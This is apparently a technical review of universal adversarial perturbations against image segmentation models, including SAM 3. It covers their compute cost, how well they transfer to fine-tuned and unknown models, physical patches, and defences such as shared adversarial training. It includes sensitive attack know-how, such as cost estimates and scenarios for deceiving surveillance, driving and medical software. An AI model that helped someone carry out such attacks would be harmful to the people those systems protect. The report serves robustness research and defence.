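UCD needs little computation. Wang and colleagues used 50 images from each of two datasets and made two updates per image. Each update covers up to four phrases, so the 200 updates cover up to 800 combinations of image and phrase. The attack also compares against each clean image's features and masks, which it computes with forward passes and no gradients. One reason so few updates suffice is that they are large. UCD optimises with Adam, which typically changes a value by up to about the learning rate in each update. The learning rate is 0.03 and the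 limit on each value is 8/255, or about 0.031, so a value can go from zero to the limit in roughly one update. The 2017 attack moved each value by one level at a time and took ten updates to reach its limit.

AdvPCS, the attack that covers clicks, boxes and phrases, trains on one frame at a time. Zhou and colleagues write that searching for the most resistant prompts adds computation. The increase is hard to quantify, but although each update uses three prompts, SAM 3's encoder processes the image only once, so three prompts should take less than three times as much computation as one. The attack improves quickly in the first few of its 15 passes through the data and levels off by the end, so an attacker who accepted a somewhat weaker pattern could stop early.

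The figure for AUV, the attack on SAM 3's memory, is a range because *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* doesn't report how many training passes each of the attack's two phases gets. The attacker makes the pattern in 10 passes through the 3,471 YouTube-VOS training videos, with eight frames per video. The first phase uses only the first frame of each video, and the second uses all eight. If nine passes belong to the first phase, the total is 3,471 × (9 × 1 + 1 × 8) = 59,007 frames. If nine belong to the second, it is 3,471 × (1 × 1 + 9 × 8) = 253,383. In both cases the attacker changes the pattern once per video in each pass, or 34,710 times in all.

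### How many steps an image-specific attack needs

The break-even point depends as much on K as on G, and there is no agreed value for K. According to Croce and Hein, two early studies of SAM's robustness used 10 steps per image and a third used 20. They used 100 themselves and called that relatively small, because attacks typically use thousands of iterations, sometimes spread over several random starting points. Croce and colleagues allowed 300 steps when they tested hardened segmentation models, while Fischer and colleagues hid most pedestrians with about 12 steps per image. Compared with a 12-step attack on each image, the street-map pattern would break even only after 14,875 images, or about eight minutes of video.

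A large K makes a universal pattern look more efficient, so a fair comparison would use the smallest K at which the image-specific attack does as much damage as the universal pattern. For SAM, that K could be well below 100, since Croce and Hein's image-specific attack was stronger at 1/255 than their universal pattern at 4/255. They don't report results for fewer than 100 steps.

Video could lower K further. Neighbouring frames look alike, so an attacker could start each frame with the perturbation from the previous one and perhaps improve it with a single step. If that worked, the attacker would have to use the street-map pattern on 178,500 images, or 99 minutes of video instead of 99 seconds, before it saved computation.

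### The cost of adding the pattern

A colour image of 1,008 by 1,008 pixels has 3,048,192 values. Each value takes one addition to apply the pattern and two comparisons to clip the result, for a total of about 9 million simple operations.

A forward pass takes far more operations. Suppose an image encoder is a transformer with 300 million weights that divides the picture into 72 × 72 = 5,184 squares of 14 by 14 pixels. The encoder uses each weight for about one multiplication and one addition per square, so a forward pass takes about 2 × 300 million × 5,184 = 3.1 trillion operations, not counting the comparisons between squares. This is about 340,000 times as many as adding the pattern.

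The difference in running time is smaller, because graphics processors are very efficient at large multiplications, while the speed of an addition depends mostly on how fast the numbers can be read from memory. An ordinary laptop can still handle the addition. Reading the frame and the pattern and writing the result moves about 9 megabytes per frame, or 274 megabytes a second at 30 frames a second.

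A gradient step costs roughly two forward passes, because the backward pass multiplies by the same weights in reverse order. (In training it costs about three, because adjusting the weights takes a further multiplication.)

Generators that take the image as input fall in between, since they need one forward pass of their own for each image. Chen and colleagues propose a measure for this called attack efficiency, the size of the attacking network divided by the size of the attacked one. (Despite the name, a lower number means a cheaper attack.) Two of their generators score 0.04 and about 2. If computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which is only roughly true, the costs compare as follows:

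| Attack | Work for each new image | Equivalent in forward passes of the attacked model |
|---|---|---|
| Image-specific, 100 steps | 100 forward and 100 backward passes | About 200 |
| Image-specific, 10 steps | 10 forward and 10 backward passes | About 20 |
| Large generator | One pass through the generator | About 2 |
| Small generator | One pass through the generator | About 0.04 |
| Universal pattern | Addition and clipping | About 0.000003 |

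A small generator takes so little computation to run that replacing it with a universal pattern saves little. The universal pattern's advantage is that the attacker doesn't need to process the image before altering it. Training a generator also takes a lot of memory, because the generator and the attacked network have to fit on the graphics card together. Chen and colleagues name this as a constraint on their design.

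### From computation to time and money

The papers on UCD, AdvPCS and AUV describe their hardware but give no running times. Wang and colleagues used one RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card with 48 GB of memory. Shen and colleagues used the same model for AUV, and Zhou and colleagues used a server with two 80 GB A100 cards.

For a rough estimate, the table uses assumed round figures of one second per gradient computation on one graphics card and $2 an hour to rent the card. One second is probably slow, since Rony and colleagues put a complete many-step attack on a large model at tens or hundreds of seconds.

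| Pattern | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| UCD | 3 minutes | $0.11 |
| SAM's embedding | 1.4 hours | $2.80 |
| AdvPCS, still images | 6.3 hours | $12.50 |
| Street map, 2017 | 50 hours | $99 |
| AUV | 16–70 hours | $33–141 |

The estimate leaves out clean forward passes and the extra computation for several prompts. Even at ten times the estimate, every pattern in the table would cost less than $1,500, so the price of computing one is unlikely to stop an attacker who has the model's weights.

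Memory may be a tighter limit than time, since a video attack has to keep the intermediate results for several frames at once. Croce and Hein had to shrink high-resolution photographs to attack the larger version of SEEM, another promptable model, because otherwise not even one image at a time would fit in the graphics card's memory.

For live video, delay matters more than total computing time. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame. The gradient steps for one image have to run one after another, so 100 steps would leave a third of a millisecond for each. If each step took 10 milliseconds, every frame would be a full second late. More graphics cards would let the attacker work on several frames at once but wouldn't shorten that delay. A universal pattern has no such delay, so an attacker might choose it for a live stream even when the number of frames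 is well below the break-even point. Someone altering a stored photograph has no deadline and can use an image-specific attack.

### What "no additional cost" leaves out

Croce and Hein write that an attacker can apply their finished pattern to unseen images without additional cost. The only computation left is adding the pattern to each image, but the attacker gives something up in return.

The main loss is in strength. In Croce and Hein's test on ADE20K, the universal pattern took 100 steps with 10 images each, or 1,000 gradient computations, which gives a simple break-even point of 10 images. But each image suffered less damage than it would have from an image-specific perturbation. One way to account for this is to compare the damage per gradient computation, which multiplies the break-even point by the ratio of the two drops in mIoU:

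adjusted break-even = (G/K) · (image-specific drop / universal drop)

| Budget | Image-specific drop | Universal drop | Adjusted break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 43.2 points | 0.9 points | 490 images |
| 2/255 | 48.2 points | 14.8 points | 33 images |
| 4/255 | 50.4 points | 39.8 points | 13 images |
| 8/255 | 52.5 points | 48.6 points | 11 images |

The adjustment hardly matters at 8/255, but at 1/255 it raises the break-even point almost fiftyfold. Even that figure overstates the universal pattern's usefulness, because reducing the mIoU of 490 images by about one point each doesn't help an attacker who wants a model to miss an object. An attacker who uses a universal pattern to save computation needs a larger perturbation, which people and detectors may notice more easily.

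The figures above cover one run and exclude the computation needed to find the right settings. Metzen and colleagues tried five values for the weight that balances hiding pedestrians against preserving the background. At 102,000 gradient computations each, the five runs took 510,000, not counting the different tile sizes and training sets. Zhou and colleagues tried several weights for box prompts and several training lengths. A later attacker can copy the published settings, but a new model or aim may require another search.

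Stretching the pattern to fit the image takes little computation. An attacker can do this once for a camera with a fixed resolution and store the result, but has to do it once per size for a collection of photographs of different sizes.

The attacker also needs access to the images to alter them between the camera and the model. If the video is compressed, the attacker has to decode every frame, add the pattern and compress the result again, which takes much more computation than adding the pattern alone.

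A new version of the model may require a new pattern, but making one takes little computation. A camera with 30 frames a second produces 2,592,000 images a day, so an attacker who repeated AdvPCS's 22,500 updates every day would use less than 0.01 gradient computations per image. The old pattern may also still work. When Wang and colleagues added their unchanged SAM 3 pattern to images for SAM 3.1, the average AP fell from 45.8% to 13.7%.

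Remaking a pattern doesn't always improve it. After Wang and colleagues retrained the part of SAM 3 that detects objects, their old pattern did more damage than one made specially for the retrained model, leaving the average AP at 20.8% rather than 32.3%. An attacker with access to both could keep using the old one. Since the old pattern was within the same budget, the result also suggests that a run of this length doesn't reliably find the strongest pattern available.

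### One attack, three results on SAM 3

Short training may also affect how strong an attack appears in a comparison. For example, three groups recomputed UAP-SAM2, the universal attack designed for SAM 2, on SAM 3 and got very different results. On still images, it did little damage in Wang and colleagues' study, severe damage in Zhou and colleagues', and an intermediate amount in Shen and colleagues'.

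| | UCD study | AdvPCS study | AUV study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training material | 100 photographs | 1,500 video frames | 3,471 videos, 8 frames each |
| Updates | 200 | 22,500 | 34,710 |
| Budget | 8/255 | 10/255 | 10/255 |
| Test prompts | Phrases | Clicks, boxes and phrases | Clicks, boxes and phrases |
| Test images | Photographs | Video frames | Photographs |
| Measure | AP | mIoU | mIoU |
| Score without an attack | 59.4% | 81.7% | 81.4% (boxes), 60.9% (phrases) |
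| Score with UAP-SAM2 | 56.8% | 11.6% | 61.9% (boxes), 32.1% (phrases) |

The difference in measures can't explain the gap between the first two studies. AP counts a mask as correct only if its IoU with the reference mask is at least 50%. If the average IoU is 11.6%, at most about 23% of the objects can reach that threshold, because a larger share would raise the average above 11.6%. The AP for the same objects would be at most about 23%, far below 56.8%.

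The difference in prompts doesn't explain it either. Wang and colleagues tested only phrases, whereas Zhou and colleagues' average covers three sets of clicks, three sets of boxes and one set of phrases. But UAP-SAM2 reduced mIoU to 26.4% or less in all seven of those tests, and to only 1.2% in Zhou and colleagues' video test with phrases.

The budget could account for part of the gap. UCD's effect on SAM 3 rises steeply between 4/255 and 8/255, and UAP-SAM2 might have a similar threshold between 8/255 and 10/255. The units are also somewhat uncertain. Wang and colleagues give their budget as 8/255 "in normalized pixel units". They define images as having values from 0 to 1, so this most naturally means 8 levels out of 255, as in the other studies. But "normalized" can also mean that software has subtracted an average from each pixel value and divided by a standard deviation. If the standard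 deviation were 0.5, a change of 8/255 after that step would be only 4 levels in the original image. Under either reading, UCD and GRAT both did severe damage within the budget, so it was large enough for a strong attack.

Training is the more likely cause, because Zhou and colleagues' version of UAP-SAM2 had more than 100 times as many updates as Wang and colleagues'. The training data also differed. Part of UAP-SAM2's loss compares neighbouring video frames, which a collection of unrelated photographs doesn't have. All three groups trained the older attacks with the same settings as their own. This makes the computation equal, but the settings may suit the new attack better. For instance, UCD's very large steps might not suit a different loss.

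Two further comparisons support this explanation. The first uses RefCOCO, a collection of photographs with descriptive phrases that both Wang and colleagues and Shen and colleagues used. UAP-SAM2 lowered AP from 57.3% to 56.6% with the short training, and mIoU from 60.9% to 32.1% with the long one. The dataset and the kind of prompt were the same, so the possible explanations for the difference are the training, the budget and the measure.

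The second is S-RA, an attack designed for the original SAM. Like UAP-SAM2, it was weak in Wang and colleagues' comparison, where it lowered AP only from 59.4% to 58.5%, but strong in Zhou and colleagues', where it cut the average image mIoU to 23.0%. Since the studies disagree about both attacks, a mistake in reproducing UAP-SAM2 alone is unlikely to explain the difference. DarkSAM was weak on still images in both studies, so longer training doesn't make every older attack effective.

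The amount of training doesn't explain all the differences in results. Shen and colleagues made even more updates than Zhou and colleagues at the same budget, yet their version of UAP-SAM2 left a score of 61.9% for boxes on still images, compared with at most 26.4% in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Shen and colleagues trained on video clips and tested on photographs from ADE20K, while Zhou and colleagues trained on separate frames and tested on frames from other videos. The results are closer on video, where the two set-ups are more alike. Averaged over three datasets each, UAP-SAM2 left about 20% for clicks and 49% for boxes in Zhou and colleagues' tests, and about 23 points for clicks and 38 for boxes in Shen and colleagues' tests, which use a slightly different measure.

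To settle the question, someone would have to train UAP-SAM2 on SAM 3 for 200 and for 22,500 updates, with the same images and budget, and test both patterns in the same way. Until then, Wang and colleagues' figure is best read as the strength of UAP-SAM2 after a very short run. It is little guide to what an attacker could do with the method given a few more hours of computing time.

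## What would an attack on a deployed system require?

Computing a universal perturbation may cost an attacker only a few dollars. The attacker also needs to know enough about a deployed product's model to make a pattern that works on it, and needs a way to get that pattern into the images the model receives. In most experiments, researchers assume the attacker has both.

### Disruption without control

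An attacker without access to the product's model has to make the perturbation on another model and rely on it transferring, which may degrade the segmentation without letting the attacker choose the result. For example, Metzen and colleagues made a perturbation on FCN-8s to force the output of a chosen street scene. It cut PSPNet's IoU from 75.8% to 8.8% but did not make PSPNet output that scene.

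A pattern that garbles the segmentation map is good enough for an attacker who only wants the software to stop working. A burglar who wants camera software to report an empty shop couldn't use it, because the garbled map might prompt someone to look at the picture. To remove one kind of object and leave the rest of the map plausible, an attacker seems to need the weights of the attacked model or of a very similar one.

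An attacker can also send altered images to the product and watch how its output changes. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that this takes thousands of interactions with the attacked model, which makes it slow and conspicuous. The attacker would need to make these queries only once for a universal pattern, but finding one that works on many images would presumably take more queries than finding one for a single image.

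### Transfer within the SAM 3 family

Patterns transfer well between some closely related models. For example, Wang and colleagues applied their SAM 3 pattern to SAM 3.1 without using SAM 3.1's gradients. The table shows SAM 3.1's average precision (AP) and the share of its clean AP that each model kept under attack.

| Dataset | SAM 3.1, no attack | SAM 3.1, pattern from SAM 3 | Share kept, SAM 3.1 | Share kept, SAM 3 |
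|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACo-Gold | 59.9% | 14.4% | 24% | 28% |
| LVIS | 51.1% | 22.2% | 43% | 48% |
| RefCOCO | 32.9% | 11.2% | 34% | 24% |
| PhraseCut | 26.1% | 7.4% | 28% | 27% |
| OpenImages | 58.8% | 13.1% | 22% | 28% |
| Average | 45.8% | 13.7% | 30% | 32% |

The pattern did about as much damage to SAM 3.1 as to the model it was made on. The two models evidently respond to images in much the same way, and they share the phrase interface and the presence score. The test is therefore good evidence that a pattern can keep working after the attacked model is updated. Wang and colleagues call this black-box transfer, but it is little evidence of whether a pattern would work against a system whose model the attacker doesn't know.

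Zhou and colleagues also report that AdvPCS patterns made for one model degrade others in the series, in a test with phrases from SA-Co. In their main results, for phrases on still images, the attack reduced mIoU from 87.5% to 0.1% on SAM 3, from 72.7% to 0.6% on SAM 3.1 and from 75.1% to 11.2% on EfficientSAM3, a smaller model trained to imitate the larger ones in the series. They don't state whether each model had its own pattern in that comparison, so the figures show that all three models are vulnerable, but not that a single pattern defeats all three. Zhou and colleagues also warn that AdvPCS may not work on conventional segmentation models, or even on SAM and SAM 2, because it targets the presence of a named concept.

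### Products built on public weights

A company that needs a segmentation model for a special purpose can fine-tune published weights, which means continuing the training on its own images. It may keep the finished model and those images secret, but anyone can download the original weights.

Xia and colleagues tested how much that starting point helps an attacker. Using only the public SAM, they attacked three fine-tuned models, one each for segmenting organs in CT scans, shadows and camouflaged objects. Their attacker knows neither the task nor the training images. The three models have completely retrained decoders, but their encoders differ from SAM's only by small additions. The medical model uses LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. The other two use adapters, which are small extra layers.

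Even small changes to the encoder can mislead an attacker, because the gradient is a product of contributions from all the layers:

attacker's gradient = g · J₁ · J₂ · … · Jₘ

true gradient = g · (J₁ + ΔJ₁) · (J₂ + ΔJ₂) · … · (Jₘ + ΔJₘ)

- g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the encoder's output.
- Jᵢ measures how strongly layer i of the public model responds to small changes in its input.
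- ΔJᵢ is the difference that fine-tuning makes to layer i, which the attacker doesn't know.

Suppose two layers have slopes of 2 and 0.5, and g is 1. The attacker's gradient for a pixel value is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the attacker raises the value. If fine-tuning has changed the second slope to −0.1, the true gradient is −0.2, and raising the value weakens the attack.

Xia and colleagues deal with this by adding random noise to the attack. Their loss measures how far the perturbation moves the encoder's final output, and adds the changes at earlier layers, weighted randomly. A perturbation that works despite the noise should depend less on the public model's exact gradients. They also start from a universal pattern, which they compute in advance from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,000 SA-1B images.

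The table shows the effect of each idea separately at a budget of 10/255. The Dice score is twice the overlap of two regions divided by the sum of their sizes, on a scale from 0 to 100. Shadow results are error rates, so a higher figure means a stronger attack, while camouflaged-object results are similarity scores, so a lower figure does.

| Attack computed on the public SAM | Organs, Dice | Shadows, error rate | Camouflaged objects, similarity |
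|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 1.4 | 0.88 |
| Basic attack | 40.8 | 4.3 | 0.37 |
| Basic attack with universal start | 37.5 | 4.7 | 0.36 |
| Basic attack with noise | 6.3 | 8.1 | 0.37 |
| Both | 5.2 | 12.5 | 0.36 |

An attacker with only the public weights could ruin the organ segmentation. The strongest earlier attack in the comparison reduced the Dice score to 25.7. The basic attack already transferred well on camouflaged objects, which Xia and colleagues attribute to those images resembling the natural photographs SAM was trained on.

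These results don't show that a fixed pattern would have the same effect, because the attack takes 11 further gradient steps on each image. For CT scans, starting from the universal perturbation also contributed little, and most of the improvement came from the noise. Wang and colleagues' universal version of this method, GRAT, severely degraded SAM 3's performance, but they had that model's weights.

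*SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) casts more doubt on whether attacks transfer to fine-tuned models. It argues that attacks which push SAM's embedding away from its clean value are not guaranteed to work on these models, and that researchers have hardly tested whether they do. It also lists limited transfer to these models as a weakness of existing methods based on universal perturbations.

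The risk probably depends on how much of the encoder a company changes. Wang and colleagues' existing pattern stayed almost as effective after they retrained only SAM 3's detector and presence score. If a company retrained the whole encoder, the attacker would know less about the deployed model, but Xia and colleagues' main tests don't include a model retrained this way.

### Models the attacker doesn't know

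An unknown system may differ from the attacker's model in architecture, training data and how it crops and resizes images. Tests within one model family keep most of these the same. A perturbation can fail to transfer outside that family, as when Croce and Hein's pattern for SAM left SEEM's output mostly stable.

Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) tested this systematically in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, although they used visible patches instead of faint patterns. They trained one patch against each of seven street-scene networks and tried every patch on every network. Each patch measures 200 by 200 pixels and covers 1.9% of a Cityscapes image, at its centre. The table shows the mIoU on validation images.

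| Network | Random patch | Its own patch | Most harmful patch from another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 90.0% | 79.1% | 89.8% |
| PIDNet-M | 86.2% | 73.2% | 86.1% |
| PIDNet-S | 86.5% | 77.9% | 86.3% |
| ICNet | 65.6% | 62.0% | 65.4% |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.1% | 65.1% | 71.2% |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.4% | 29.9% | 68.4% |
| SegFormer | 81.2% | 44.9% | 81.0% |

The patches work on new images but not on new models. A patch made for one network never lowered another network's mIoU by more than about a quarter of a percentage point compared with a random patch. This was true even among the three PIDNets, which share a design and differ mainly in size.

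Aggarwal and colleagues' OmniPatch covers the same share of the image but did transfer to other networks. Its training differed in several ways, including the use of two networks with very different designs. An attacker who doesn't know the model may therefore do better by training against several, but can't tell whether the result works without trying it on the product.

### Digital access to the image

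Most of the attacks in the earlier sections assume the attacker can set pixel values exactly. On someone else's system, this means altering the image between the camera sensor and the model, for example in the camera's software, on the network or in a stored file.

An attacker with that much control could often do something simpler. For example, a burglar who controls a shop's video stream could replay a recording of the empty shop, which would deceive people as well as software. A faint pattern is useful mainly when the software has to misread a picture that must still look current and genuine to a person.

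Access is easiest for people who supply the image themselves, because anyone who uploads a photograph to a web service can alter it first without breaking into anything. They also have time to compute an image-specific perturbation, but that takes some skill and a suitable computer. Someone without either could still use a universal pattern made by somebody else.

### What a camera does to a faint pattern

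An attacker without digital access has to put the pattern in front of the camera. A universal perturbation covers the whole picture, including the sky, so no ordinary object in the scene can carry it. The attacker must instead place it on or near the lens, as with the semi-transparent sticker that Mummadi and colleagues mention. The examples below are simple calculations, not measurements from a real camera.

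A sticker on the lens is too close to be in focus, so each point on it spreads over many pixels. This blur averages out fine detail, much as shrinking the picture erased the chessboard pattern in the earlier example. Broad patches of light and dark are more likely to survive.

A sticker's effect also depends on the lighting. A universal perturbation adds a fixed amount to each pixel value, but a sticker absorbs a share of the light. If one spot absorbs 4%, a pixel value of 200 drops by 8 and a value of 50 drops by only 2, though the exact numbers would differ because cameras process the values further. In a dark scene, the change could be far smaller than the budget the attacker planned for, and UCD, for example, is almost harmless at half its usual budget.

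Cropping matters because the attacker computes each value of the pattern for a particular position. For example, shifting a chessboard pattern of one-pixel squares by one pixel turns it into its negative. A camera that crops its picture to stabilise it may change the alignment from frame to frame, and a slightly misplaced sticker has the same effect.

Compression can either erase the pattern or distort it. JPEG describes each small block of the picture as a sum of waves, then divides the strength of each wave by a step size and rounds the result. Suppose the step size is 16 and the pattern contributes 6 to one of the waves:

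| The photograph's own contribution | Stored without the pattern | Stored with the pattern | Effect of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6/16 rounds to 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 20/16 rounds to 1, or 16 | 26/16 rounds to 2, or 32 | 16 |

In the first case the pattern disappears, and in the second its effect grows. Fine-grained patterns tend to be degraded most, because photographs contain little fine detail and compression usually applies larger steps to fine detail.

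Cropping and compression can also weaken a digital attack if they happen after the attacker has added the pattern. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT). For an untargeted attack, it looks for the pattern that maximises this average:

average over images x and transformations t of L( f( t(x + δ) ), y )

Each t is a random change, such as a different scale, angle or brightness. The pattern has to work under all of these changes, so one that needs exact pixel values scores badly.

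### Printed patches

Physical attacks on segmentation mostly use visible patches. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes these attacks as little explored and suggests that this may be because segmentation resembles object detection, which researchers have studied more.

Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues used EOT to make patches, including one for a billboard in a particular scene, and tested them in digital images, in the driving simulator CARLA and in the real world (*Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, 2022). The patches outperformed earlier ones but were notably less effective in the real world, so the researchers questioned whether such attacks matter in practice for driving. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), a survey, adds that the segmentation models in this study were harder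 to corrupt than classifiers and object detectors usually are.

A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (2022), found that digital and physical patches both had visible effects, but often only near the patch. A patch on a billboard might therefore damage the segmentation of the billboard and its surroundings without hiding a pedestrian on the other side of the road.

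Shekhar and colleagues found the same local effect on convolutional networks. SegFormer, the only transformer in their study, behaved differently. In one example, a patch made SegFormer label sky and vegetation far from the patch as "building". Patches might do more damage as transformers replace convolutional networks, but this test was digital.

Their version of EOT also leaves the patch's size, angle and brightness fixed, because they transform the street scene before pasting the patch on. A printed patch would shrink with distance and darken in the shade along with everything else. They still consider their approach more realistic, because the patch should work in its standard form whatever the scene looks like.

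At least one printed patch has fooled a segmentation network. In *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022), researchers optimised a patch in simulation, printed it and made a network segment a real cylinder as a cube. The experiment shows that a patch can still work after being printed and photographed, but it used simple geometric shapes, a much easier setting than a busy street.

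Another practical problem is that people may notice a strange patch. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024) addresses this with patches that look like manhole covers. The patches mislead both segmentation models and models that estimate distance. The evidence for their effect in driving comes from what the paper calls physical simulations, so it is weaker than evidence from a real camera on a real road.

The patch studies described here from 2025 and 2026 used only digital images. The real-world tests date from 2022, before SAM was released, so they can't show how well a printed patch would work on a promptable model.

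### Driving

None of these experiments attacked a deployed system, and they can't show whether anyone has used a universal perturbation against one. The consequences for driving, surveillance and medicine are therefore partly a matter of judgement. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical methods for AI safety, pointed out that most attacks involve only one component of an automated driving system. At the time, it was not known whether the errors carry through to later stages.

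To add a full-image pattern, an attacker would have to tamper with the car's camera or its connection to the computer. Someone with that much access could probably sabotage the car in cruder ways. A printed patch requires no access to the car, but the real-world results suggest its effect would be weak and local.

If the segmentation fails, another sensor may still detect the obstacle. Radar and lidar measure distance with radio waves and laser light, so a pattern in the camera image doesn't affect them directly. How much they help depends on whether the car has them and which sensor its software prioritizes when their readings conflict. A driver who is paying attention may also brake.

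A pattern on every frame is more dangerous than an occasional error. At 50 kilometres an hour and 20 frames a second, a car travels about 0.7 metres between frames, so the software can tolerate losing an object in a single frame. A universal pattern could suppress the object in frame after frame. Software that waits for consistent results across several frames would then get the same wrong answer each time.

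A missed pedestrian is the most obvious danger, but false obstacles can also cause accidents. Shekhar and colleagues show a patch that makes PIDNet-L predict pavement in the middle of the road, which they say could lead to emergency braking or an abrupt turn. An attacker doesn't need precise control over the output for this. Hiding pedestrians while keeping the rest of the street plausible is harder, and the transfer results suggest that it would require access to the car's own model or a closely related one.

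### Fixed surveillance cameras

A universal perturbation is better suited to a fixed camera than to one on a moving car, because most of the scene already matches the segmentation map the attacker wants. A sticker on the lens would also stay in the same position relative to the scene. Possible attackers include an insider with access to the video system, an intruder on its network and anyone who can reach the camera.

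A guard watching the video would still see the burglar, because the perturbation is faint. The attack therefore works best where software selects the footage that people watch. Door contacts and motion detectors can raise the alarm without the camera. The recording still shows the burglary, so an investigator could watch it later, and the likely harm is a late response.

If an operator uses a segmentation model to pixelate faces for privacy before publishing a video, an attacker who wants to expose them only needs the model to find nothing, which is what the universal attacks on SAM 3 do best. A person who checked the video before publication would notice the visible faces, but an automatic system might publish it unchecked.

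### Medical imaging

Medical scans reach the segmentation software as digital files, so an attacker would need access to the scanner's software, the hospital network or the image archive. Lenses and lighting wouldn't distort the pattern, but software that rescales the scan could still weaken it.

The Dice score of 5.2 in Xia and colleagues' test means that the predicted organs barely overlapped the real ones. A radiologist who looked at the result would probably notice at once, and the main harm would be the time spent redrawing the outlines. But if software measured organ volumes in thousands of scans and nobody looked at the masks, even an error this large could go undetected.

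A small error could do more harm than a large one because it is easier to miss. Doctors use outlines of tumours and nearby organs to plan radiotherapy, and a boundary that is a few millimetres off could direct radiation at healthy tissue or leave part of a tumour untreated. Xia and colleagues' attack only pushes the encoder's output as far as possible from its value for the clean image, so it isn't designed to produce such an error. An attacker who wanted to move a boundary by a chosen amount would need a targeted attack, and probably access to the hospital's own model.

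## Which defences help, and at what price?

Universal perturbations, unlike image-specific ones, add the same pattern to every image, so a defender can look for that pattern, subtract it or train a model to ignore it. The best evidence so far is for adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked images. Defences that need less compute have mostly failed for SAM 2 and SAM 3, and some lower accuracy on clean images by more than the attack does.

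### What a fixed pattern gives away

Averaging many attacked images can reveal a universal perturbation, because the same pattern is added to each one. Suppose the brightness of one pixel has a standard deviation of 60 levels across images, and the attacker adds 8 levels to it. That change is hard to detect in a single image, but averaging 900 unrelated images reduces the standard deviation to 60/√900 = 2 levels and leaves the 8-level shift unchanged. A defender who knows the normal average for each pixel could then estimate the pattern and subtract it. This wouldn't work against image-specific perturbations, which differ from image to image and largely cancel in the average.

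This is only a calculation, and none of the attack papers on SAM 2 and SAM 3 tests the idea. Neighbouring video frames look alike, so a camera would need far more than 900 frames. An attacker could also make several patterns and switch between them, since each one takes so little to produce.

Training a model against known patterns has a similar weakness. Mummadi and colleagues describe earlier classifier defences that compute a set of universal patterns and then fine-tune the model to resist them. These defences made the models only slightly more robust, probably because the models overfitted to those patterns. Computing a new universal pattern for every training update would address this but take far too much computation, because finding a pattern that works on new images requires many images and steps.

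### Sharing one perturbation within a group

Shared adversarial training, which Mummadi and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a compromise. The perturbation has to work only on a small group of training images, so it is cheap to compute. Each update of the model works like this:

1. Divide a batch of training images into groups of s images.
2. Give each group one random starting pattern.
3. Compute the gradient for every image, average the gradients within each group and take a PGD step. Do this four or five times.
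4. Add each group's pattern to its images and adjust the model's weights to reduce w · (loss on attacked images) + (1 − w) · (loss on clean images).

Here s is the number of images that share a perturbation. A batch of 128 images uses two perturbations when s = 64 and 128 when s = 1, which is ordinary adversarial training. Both versions compute 128 gradients per step, so sharing adds almost no computation. On CIFAR-10, a pass through the training images took 189 seconds with either version, compared with 3,118 and 3,840 seconds for two earlier defences against universal perturbations.

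The weight w and the budget used in training determine how much clean accuracy the developer gives up for robustness, and the group size affects how much robustness they gain. Mummadi and colleagues measured robustness by searching for the smallest universal pattern that makes a classifier wrong on 75% of images, so a higher figure means a more robust classifier.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Smallest successful pattern |
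|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.3% | 14.9/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared, s = 64 | No loss | 22.7/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared, s = 64 | 90% | 44.1/255 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Ordinary | 77.6% | 8.4/255 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Shared, s = 32 | No loss | 15.0/255 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Shared, s = 32 | 72.7% | 25.6/255 |

Ordinary adversarial training did surprisingly well on CIFAR-10. At the same clean accuracy, its figure was only about 5 levels below the figure for training with groups of 64 images. Groups of eight did about as well as single images, and preliminary tests suggested that groups larger than 64 bring little further benefit.

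### Shared training on street scenes

For segmentation, Mummadi and colleagues fine-tuned an FCN-8s network on Cityscapes, again at 1,024 by 512 pixels. They used the 2017 street map as the attack's target and counted an attack as successful if the network gave at least 95% of pixels the target's class. They chose the settings so that both kinds of adversarial training reduced the clean IoU from 49.3% to about 45%.

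The table shows the smallest perturbation that succeeded against each version of the network.

| Training | Universal, street map | Universal, untargeted | Image-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.9/255 | 8.5/255 | About 3/255 |
| Adversarial, one image per pattern | 62.5/255 | 25/255 | 11/255 |
| Shared, five images per pattern | 111.7/255 | 47.8/255 | 5.9/255 |

To force the street map onto the network with shared training, an attacker needs a pattern that changes pixel values by up to 44% of their full range. The target street is clearly visible in this pattern and dominates the original picture. Anyone looking at the picture would notice the attack, but software running unattended would not detect it.

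Shared training protects less well against image-specific attacks than ordinary adversarial training does. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that this is because an image-specific perturbation can both add features of the target scene and weaken features already in the picture, such as the edges of a windowsill. A universal perturbation can't weaken edges whose position the attacker doesn't know, so it has to add features. Shared training mostly teaches the network to ignore added features. Developers who expect both kinds of attack have to decide which is the greater threat.

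The table's comparison of the two kinds of training doesn't isolate the effect of group size, because the shared version trained at a budget of 30/255 and the ordinary version at 8/255. Mummadi and colleagues also tested the universal patterns on only 16 images. The figures are upper limits on robustness, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller pattern.

The 95% threshold is demanding too. In the 2017 experiment, a pattern at 10/255 made the network assign 91% of pixels their target class, which would count as a failed attack under this threshold. The figures therefore don't show how accurate the hardened network remains at the usual 8/255 or 10/255, or whether an attacker could still hide pedestrians at that strength.

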